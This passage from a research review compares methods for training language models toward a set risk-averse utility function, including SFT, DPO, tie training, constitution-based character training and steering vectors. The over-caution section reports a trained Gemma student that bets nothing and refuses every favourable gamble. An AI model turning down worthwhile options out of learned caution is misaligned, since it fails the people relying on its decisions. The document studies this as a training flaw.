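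The underlying theory assumes that a model adds up weighted features and that training changes the weights only a little. Under these assumptions, DPO and RLHF give some weight to spurious features even with unlimited, correctly labelled data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which credits the DPO result to Moya and colleagues, attributes the problem to two patterns in the data. The chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average, and that feature correlates with the features that make an answer good.

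When two answers are equally good, only spurious features can make the model prefer one of them. Suppose the model's DPO margin, which is β times the change in log-odds, favours the first answer by 2. A label for the first answer strengthens this preference with a push of 0.12 × β, while a label for the second weakens it with a push of 0.88 × β. If half the labels favour each answer, the average push weakens the preference until the margin is zero.

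An experiment with Llama 3.2 1B tested this on hotel recommendations. Price, star rating, amenities and distance to a convention centre determined which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size had a 0.99 correlation with quality. The table shows the model's accuracy when the test kept, removed or reversed that correlation.

| DPO training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
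|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, similar in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, different in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties had more training data, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because both kinds of tie added the same amount of data and those with more contrast helped more. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed at around 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once the training set had 32,000 pairs. But a correlation of 0.99 is extreme, so the benefit may be smaller on more varied data.

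For most tasks, the hard part is finding equally good answers. A judge who is swayed by spurious features may also misjudge which answers are tied. A utility function removes this difficulty, because a program can adjust one payoff until two lotteries have exactly the same expected utility. *Selective Tie Learning* selects the ties with the most influence on spurious features from a fixed pool, for use when the training budget is limited.

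In RiskAverseOOD, tie training did no better than ordinary SFT at astronomical stakes. This may be because the worked answers already include the utility function, which shows the model which features matter. The ties also replaced 300 ordinary questions, whereas the hotel experiment added them to the full set.

### Why SFT did better than DPO

DPO also had worked answers, so they do not explain SFT's lead. Dhoot and colleagues reran the training methods with the released data and settings, and listed the details.

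| Setting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 answers | 600 pairs |
| Passes through the data | 4 | 3 |
| Examples per update | 16 | 16 |
| Number of updates | 250 | About 113 |
| Maximum length | 4,096 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| β | None | 0.10 |

The simplest explanation for the gap is that SFT used two thirds more questions and more than twice as many updates. The shorter length limit could also have hurt DPO, since cutting off a long answer removes the final choice. A DPO run with 1,000 pairs and 250 updates would show how much of the gap remains.

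SFT teaches the model to write the CARA calculation in the worked answers, while DPO only makes that calculation more likely relative to the rejected, risk-neutral one. If the starting model's own answers resemble neither, DPO may change them little.

The value of β makes this more likely with long answers. At β = 0.10, the weight on DPO's gradient falls to 9% of its starting value once the log-odds between the two answers have moved by 30. If each answer has 300 tokens, an average change of 0.05 in log-probability per token is enough. The loss can therefore become small while the way the model answers hardly changes. A lower β would let training continue for longer, but it still wouldn't directly reward writing the CARA calculation. Running SFT first, or adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, would train the model directly to write it.

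The choice of rejected answers probably doesn't explain DPO's lower score. All the rejected answers were risk-neutral, so the training pairs didn't train the model against too much caution. That could cause mistakes on the too-risk-averse set, but at astronomical stakes the only wrong answers are the risky ones, which the pairs directly train against. Adding over-cautious rejected answers would make the training signal more balanced but might not raise the cooperate rate.

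Broader research gives some reason to expect that a model trained to write worked answers will generalise well. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment with boxed answers, stating the rule in the training text made the behaviour spread to unrelated questions. Dhoot and colleagues cite several other studies from 2026 in which explanations of values generalised better than rules or demonstrations. These findings favour training on reasons, which SFT on worked answers does more directly than DPO, but the studies did not compare SFT with DPO.

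The work on spurious features does not settle the comparison between DPO and SFT either, because its theorems cover DPO and RLHF but not SFT. SFT should be vulnerable to the same problem, since its loss can coincide with DPO's on single-letter answers. An attitude trained with DPO also carried over to the four-option tests in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, but those tests did not include SFT models or stakes nearly this large.

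SFT's lead may also depend on the model. In the rerun by Dhoot and colleagues on four newer models, which of SFT, tie training and DPO did best at larger stakes varied by model.

### From imaginary to real stakes

The stakes in RiskAverseOOD are larger but still imaginary. People tend to become more risk-averse when a bet is real, and Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar change in some models that had no special risk training. They gave the tokens in their gambles consequences involving either GPU cores or the steering of an AI's behaviour. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi had been less cautious when choosing for AIs than for other recipients, but they became more cautious when choosing for themselves or another AI once the tokens had consequences.

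The kind of consequence also affected some models' choices. Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were more cautious when steering was at stake than when GPU cores were, whether they were choosing for themselves or for another AI. Llama and Kimi showed this difference only when choosing for themselves, while Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.6, GLM-5.2 and Gemini treated the two consequences alike. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that steering may matter more because it changes the model's behaviour directly, rather than just its resources.

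If models trained on small gambles reacted the same way, real stakes would make them less likely to rebel but might make some more likely to choose the over-cautious "steal" option. Mikaelson and colleagues could not establish whether the models believed the consequences were real. Researchers could test part of this without large stakes by paying a trained model small real sums and comparing its choices with those it makes when the same sums are imaginary.

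## Can a risk attitude be set without labelled choices?

A written description is enough to make current open models risk-averse. With the target utility function in the prompt, four of them chose the option that maximized it in 83% to 89% of gambles. Training the same attitude into the weights gave less consistent results, and worked answers were still a better way to teach most of the models which gambles are worth taking.

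### A description in the prompt

Dhoot and colleagues call their description a constitution. It lists first-person statements about the model's attitude to money, computing power and other resources. Eight core statements give the CARA formula with α = 0.01 per dollar and commit the model to writing out each option's expected utility before it chooses. One statement, "I am risk-averse, not timid", is meant to discourage the model from refusing good bets. Another limits the caution to the model's own resources, so that the model follows a user's risk preferences when it handles the user's money. The last lets developers change α for a particular task.

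Half of the twelve versions describe an identity ("I am risk-averse") and half describe a procedure ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control..."). The versions also differ in whether they list values of the utility curve and in how many worked gambles they include (zero, two or four). A worked gamble is effectively a labelled choice, but versions without any produced the best trained model in three cases out of four.

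Dhoot and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B on the medium, high and astronomical stakes of RiskAverseOOD. Without a constitution, the models chose the "cooperate" option in 10% to 44% of cases. With one, they chose it in at least 83% of cases for every version and model. Labelled examples in the prompt had not helped Wang, Li and Chen's older models, but Dhoot and colleagues' prompt stated the formula.

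Character training is meant to make the model behave as if the constitution were always in its prompt, so that the risk attitude remains when the prompt is removed.

### Training the description into the model

The method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has the constitution in its system prompt. The student doesn't, and only the student's adapter changes. In each step, the student writes four answers to each of 32 questions about uncertain decisions. The teacher then computes how likely it would have been to write each token of those answers, and training adjusts the student according to

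ln( P_student(token) / P_teacher(token) )

If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 10%, the natural log of the student's probability divided by the teacher's is 1.39, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the log ratio is −0.69, and training makes the token more likely. The average of this log ratio over the student's own answers is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. It reaches zero when the student, without being given the constitution, matches the teacher's probabilities.

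For a one-token answer, this is the RLHF problem from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, with β = 1 and the untrained model as the reference. The reward for an answer is how much the constitution raises its log-probability. The constitution therefore replaces the choice labels, and the student's log-odds end up equal to the teacher's. The student keeps its old risk attitude only to the extent that the attitude still influences the teacher. The teacher also limits what the student can learn, so if the model misapplies the formula when prompted, the student will learn the same mistakes.

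The 960 training questions were open-ended, such as whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one with a 20% raise. None listed gambles with stated probabilities to choose from, so the student's training did not include the benchmark's format. Training ran for 500 steps and, for each risk-averse constitution, used 24 to 31 million tokens that the student generated.

### Results on the benchmark's own format

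For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues reran SFT, tie training and DPO on the data that Zhang and colleagues released. They used rank-32 adapters for all three methods, as in character training. They used a cosine learning-rate schedule for SFT and a linear one for DPO, and for DPO they also compressed the base model to 4 bits per weight. The table gives the average cooperate rate over the three levels of stakes.

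| Model | No training | SFT | Tie training | DPO | Average student | Best student | Best student's teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44% | 69% | 52% | 47% | 49% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19% | 19% | 16% | 43% | 32% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 66% | 59% | 11% | 77% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 47% | 89% | 13% | 69% | 91% | 88% |

No method did best on all four models. SFT did best on the smaller Qwen model, though more than 5% of its answers there were unreadable and left out of the score. DPO did best on the larger Qwen model but left both Gemma models almost unchanged. The best students scored highest on the Gemma models, but each was the best of twelve, while every other method had a single run. The average student, which is a fairer comparison, scored 57% across the four models, against 54% for tie training, 50% for SFT and 29% for DPO.

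Character training also used more data. SFT used 1,000 answers four times each, cut off at 4,096 tokens, for a total of at most 16 million tokens. The amount of data mattered a great deal on Gemma, where the best 31B student cooperated 21% of the time after 2 million tokens, 31% after 4 million and 74% after 8 million, so the method would have seemed to hardly work in a shorter experiment.

Results from three control constitutions confirm that a constitution's content matters as well as the training. A risk-seeking constitution brought both Gemma models down to about 3%. An unrelated one, about a character who looks after a small-town mineral museum, left them at 22% and 19%. Describing an identity worked better than describing a procedure on all four models, with the largest difference on Gemma 4 31B (80% against 57%). Adding worked gambles generally didn't help and often lowered the score.

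Dhoot and colleagues conclude that Gemma takes on a character much more readily than Qwen, but the test instructions may explain part of the difference. In this test every model was told to think briefly, not to explain its calculations and to return only the label of its choice, whereas the constitution calls for a written calculation. A Qwen student that had learned to write out the calculation might have skipped it to follow the test instructions. After training, the larger Qwen students were very close to their teachers on the training questions, with a KL divergence of about 0.012 per token, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for Gemma. The results on other formats also suggest that the Qwen students had learned more than their menu scores imply.

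### Results on changed formats

The four changed formats ranged from a decision hidden in a longer task to a free choice of how much to bet, and none included the instruction to be brief. The table shows how often, on average, each model made the target's choice.

| Model | No training | SFT | Tie training | DPO | Best student | Its teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55% | 55% | 57% | 52% | 90% | 82% |
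| Qwen3.8 27B | 28% | 46% | 50% | 49% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 47% | 85% | 83% | 46% | 77% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 63% | 83% | 51% | 75% | 84% |

The order of the two families is now reversed. The Qwen students, which had done poorly on the menus, beat their own teachers and every method trained on labelled answers. On Gemma, tie training beat the student on both models, SFT beat it only on the smaller one, and DPO did worse than the student on both. Each format had only 64 to 70 questions, but the gaps on Qwen are far too large to be due to chance.

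They may still be due in large part to how Dhoot and colleagues trained the comparison models. Following the released recipe, they trained the Qwen models on examples with the calculations in the thinking channel, a separate part of the output for reasoning, but thinking mode was off in the tests. They also trained the Qwen models with the benchmark's system prompt, which the changed formats left out. The Gemma models were trained with no system prompt and with the calculations in the ordinary answer.

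The lengths of the answers support this explanation. When asked how much of a budget to bet, the Qwen models trained with SFT gave a median answer of nine tokens and almost always bet everything. The Gemma models trained the same way wrote more than 700 tokens and often bet a sensible amount. SFT may therefore have taught Qwen a calculation that it had no room to make in the test. Retraining the Qwen models with the calculations in the ordinary answer would show how much of character training's advantage remains. In any case, the students scored well, at 90% and 95%, after seeing either no labelled gambles or only the four in their teacher's prompt.

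### Over-caution

The best Gemma 4 31B student shows that a description can make a model risk-averse, as intended, but more strongly than the target. The student made the target's choice on every question in three of the changed formats. In the fourth, it bet nothing on all 64 questions, although the target would have bet between 8% and 69% of the budget. It also refused every favourable gamble near the target's indifference point.

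The teacher accepted all of those gambles, so the constitution itself was not at fault. The teacher usually worked through the budget questions in several hundred tokens, while the student's median answer was two tokens long. The student seems to have learned that caution is usually right without learning the calculation that shows when it isn't. The training questions may have encouraged this, because they rarely gave probabilities. That left the teacher with little to calculate, and it mostly demonstrated a cautious tone.

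Gemma 4 12B had a different problem. Its teacher accepted only 58% of the favourable gambles, and its best student closely matched that at 59%. Both Qwen students accepted at least 97%.

Worked answers did better on RiskAverseOOD's own test for too much caution. On Gemma 4 31B, SFT and tie training both chose correctly in at least 96% of cases, while the best student did so in 62%, below the untrained model's 82%. A worked answer shows the calculation on gambles with exact numbers, including those where the risk is worth taking. That seems to be the main thing labelled data add to a written description. It could be combined with character training by including numerical gambles among the student's questions.

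### Whose resources, and how soon

The best Gemma 4 31B student learned to be cautious mainly with its own resources, in line with the constitution. It made the CARA choice in 81% of gambles over GPU-hours, up from 23% before training. The rate stayed at 15% for lives saved and rose only from 21% to 26% for a user's money. The low rate for a user's money counts as a failure on the benchmark but fits the constitution. Tie training raised the same model's rate for a user's money to 81%, evidently because labelled answers about the model's own money taught it a general rule about money. The best Gemma 4 12B student distinguished less between its own resources and a user's, and reached 57% for a user's money.

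Character training also made all four models choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later more often. The average rate rose from 55% to 68% on Qwen3.5 9B, from 33% to 72% on Qwen3.8 27B, from 25% to 43% on Gemma 4 12B and from 7% to 26% on Gemma 4 31B. On Gemma, training on the unrelated constitution had almost no effect on this rate, so the change comes from the content about risk. On Qwen3.8 27B, the unrelated constitution raised the rate to 53%, so about half of the increase there may come from character training in general.

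The change may partly follow from the target, though Dhoot and colleagues treat it as a side effect. If utility is set to zero at $0, a CARA agent with α = 0.01 gets 0.9933 units of utility from $500 and 0.99995 from $1,000. If it values next year's utility 1% less than today's, it takes $500 now over $1,000 in a year. Such impatience would matter for Forethought's proposal to pay AIs in small instalments, because the AIs would value the later instalments less.

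Other abilities changed little. The students' average score on MMLU-Redux stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the untrained model's. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the average rose for three models and fell by about three points for Qwen3.5 9B.

### Describing an attitude and acting on it

The same experiments show that a model's description of itself can differ from its choices. Dhoot and colleagues asked the models whether they would say things like "I prefer investing money in less risky financial investments". The six Qwen3.8 27B students trained on identity statements gave the risk-averse answer 93% to 97% of the time but chose the cooperate option in only 30% to 39% of the gambles. Gemma 4 31B showed the opposite pattern after tie training. It chose the cooperate option 89% of the time but still gave the risk-averse answer to 53% of the statements, which is about chance.

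This gap is a problem for any method that trains on statements to change choices. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested such a method in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They wanted a model to choose as a particular person would, given a short description (a persona) of that person's age, job and interests. They found that DPO improved a model's attitude to losses.

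In the preprint of the same title, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) had a language model write 400 personas. The model to be trained then classified each persona as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse. For a risk-seeking persona, the chosen answer was a statement such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and the rejected answer was a statement expressing a different attitude. They used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct on these pairs, which contain no lotteries.

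The labels can be no more accurate than the model's predictions about people. Llama classified 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk-averse. Studies of human behaviour also find that women are more risk-averse on average, but training on such labels teaches the model to rely on the stereotype when it advises an individual.

To test the result, Liu, Yang and Tam wrote new personas and asked the model to choose, as each persona would, between a lottery and each of seven sure sums. The point where the model switched from the sure sum to the lottery gave a certainty equivalent. They estimated the parameters of prospect theory from these certainty equivalents. The table gives the preprint's estimates for Llama with two kinds of persona.

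| Persona | Training | Exponent for gains | Loss-aversion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | Before | 1.208 | 0.42 |
| Risk-seeking | After | 1.213 | 0.16 |
| Risk-averse | Before | 1.220 | 0.32 |
| Risk-averse | After | 1.212 | 0.55 |

Before training, the model wrongly made the cautious persona less averse to losses than the bold one. After training, the cautious persona was more averse. OLMo's two factors were both 1.03 before training, then changed to 0.98 for the bold persona and 1.09 for the cautious one. So training on statements carried over to choices between lotteries.

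The effect on gains was negligible. Ignoring decision weights, the trained Llama model values a coin flip for $100 at $56.48 as the bold persona and $56.43 as the cautious one. Both are risk-seeking, since the flip's expected value is $50. The cautious persona's loss factor of 0.55 is also far below the usual human estimate of 2.25, and with these parameters it would accept an even chance of winning or losing $100. The sure sums in the test were about 12% apart, which could have hidden small changes but not a realistic difference between an accountant and a skydiver.

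A statement such as "I prefer safe investments" gives the direction of a risk attitude but not its degree. It is consistent with both γ = 0.71 and γ = 2, and adding more statements like it would not help. The constitution avoids this problem by stating the formula and the value of α. DPO on statements is therefore better suited to making a model's choices differ between people than to matching a given utility function.

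### Steering vectors

Activation steering changes a model's risk attitude without training its weights. The hard part is finding an activation vector that corresponds to risk. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, derived one from the model's own choices, which need no labels because no answer counts as right or wrong.

They first measured which gambles Gemma 2 9B Instruct tends to choose. All the gambles paid $0, $50 or $100 and differed only in the probabilities. In each of 3,000 rounds, the model chose between two gambles, and a random new one replaced the gamble it rejected. If the model chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, the gambles it keeps form a sample in which each appears in proportion to its strength. The method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of sampling from an unknown distribution. For a model that follows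 the logit choice rule, a gamble's strength is e^(k × EU), where EU is its expected utility, so the logarithm of its frequency equals k × EU plus a constant.

Next, they asked the model how attractive each gamble was and recorded its activations. They fit a regression to predict the frequencies from the activations and used its coefficients as the steering vector. For comparison, they made a second vector the same way from certainty equivalents the model stated directly. A third vector was the average difference between the activations for words about risk and those for words about safety.

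The researchers scaled each vector to length one, multiplied it by a number between −900 and +900 and added it at every token position in one layer. They measured the effect on four choices.

| | Likely outcome | Unlikely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 80% chance of $4,000, or a sure $3,000 | 5% chance of $100, or a sure $5 |
| Losses | 80% chance of losing $4,000, or a sure loss of $3,000 | 5% chance of losing $100, or a sure loss of $5 |

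Adding either the vector based on the model's choices or the one based on its stated values made the model take the risky option more often, and subtracting either made it do so less often. The vector based on words had little effect, so a direction that separates talk of risk from talk of safety apparently does not drive the choice. The same gap between describing a risk attitude and acting on it appears in the trained models.

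Whether the successful vectors represent risk is less clear. The regression finds what distinguishes gambles the model prefers from those it doesn't, and the model may prefer a gamble mainly because it pays more on average. Adding the vector could therefore strengthen the model's preference for every gamble without changing how it weighs risk against payoff. The four choices can't distinguish this effect from a change in risk attitude, because the two options in each have equal or nearly equal expected payoffs, so a small shift toward either option can decide the choice.

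Steering the model's choices worked best at layer 39, near the end of the network. Zhu and colleagues also steered the model's ratings of how risky real events are, and for these the vector from the Markov chain worked best at layer 8. One vector at one layer therefore doesn't act as a general control for risk. They also selected the best layer using the same four choices on which they reported the effect, so the effect would probably be somewhat smaller on new gambles.

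Changing the steering multiplier changes a model's risk attitude immediately, without retraining. But because the multiplier isn't γ or α, a researcher who wanted a particular utility function would have to try several multipliers, fit a utility function to the choices at each one and pick the closest. They would still need the target's choices or certainty equivalents to do this. Even then, the steered model might not follow that function at other stakes. Zhang and colleagues found that steering raised the cooperate rate at astronomical stakes less than any of their training methods did.

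### Setting a risk level at the time of use

Risk-conditioned fine-tuning, a method from September 2026, also lets users choose the level of caution, because a single trained model takes the risk level as an input. The constitution's adjustable α has the same purpose, but Dhoot and colleagues scored their models only against α = 0.01.

The two methods use different definitions of risk. Risk-conditioned fine-tuning is meant to steer a model away from its worst-scoring outputs, and its success is measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR). The CVaR at level a is the average of the worst fraction a of the results. If a model's answers to a prompt score 9 in 90% of cases and 1 in the rest, their average score is 8.2, but the CVaR at 20% is only 5. A model that always scores 7 has a lower average but a higher CVaR, so training for CVaR would favour it. This preference makes sense when a single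 harmful or absurd answer does more damage than many excellent ones can repair.

CVaR can also be a rule for choosing between lotteries. At a level of 40%, option A in the example pair has a CVaR of $200 and option B has one of $50, so the rule selects A. For the coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the CVaR is zero at any level up to 50%, and it exceeds a sure $40 only at levels above about 83%. The rule is risk-averse, but it is not an expected utility function. At a level of 40%, it depends only on the worst 40% of outcomes, so raising the coin flip's prize to $1 million would not change its CVaR. A CRRA or CARA agent takes every outcome into account, even if the CARA agent values a larger prize only slightly more.

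The more important difference is that the results in fine-tuning are the scores of the model's own answers, whereas a lottery's results are the payoffs described in the question. Suppose the scoring rule gives full marks for choosing the option with the highest expected payoff. A model trained for a high CVaR on that score would take the coin flip over the $40 as reliably as it could. It would therefore be risk-neutral about money, even though it was trained to avoid low scores.

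*Risk-Aware Direct Preference Optimization Under Nested Risk Measure* uses "risk-aware" in yet another sense, where the risk is the trained model's drift from the reference model. The method changes DPO so that a risk measure, applied token by token, limits this drift. A tighter limit could hinder teaching a new attitude to gambles, because it would help preserve the attitude the model started with.
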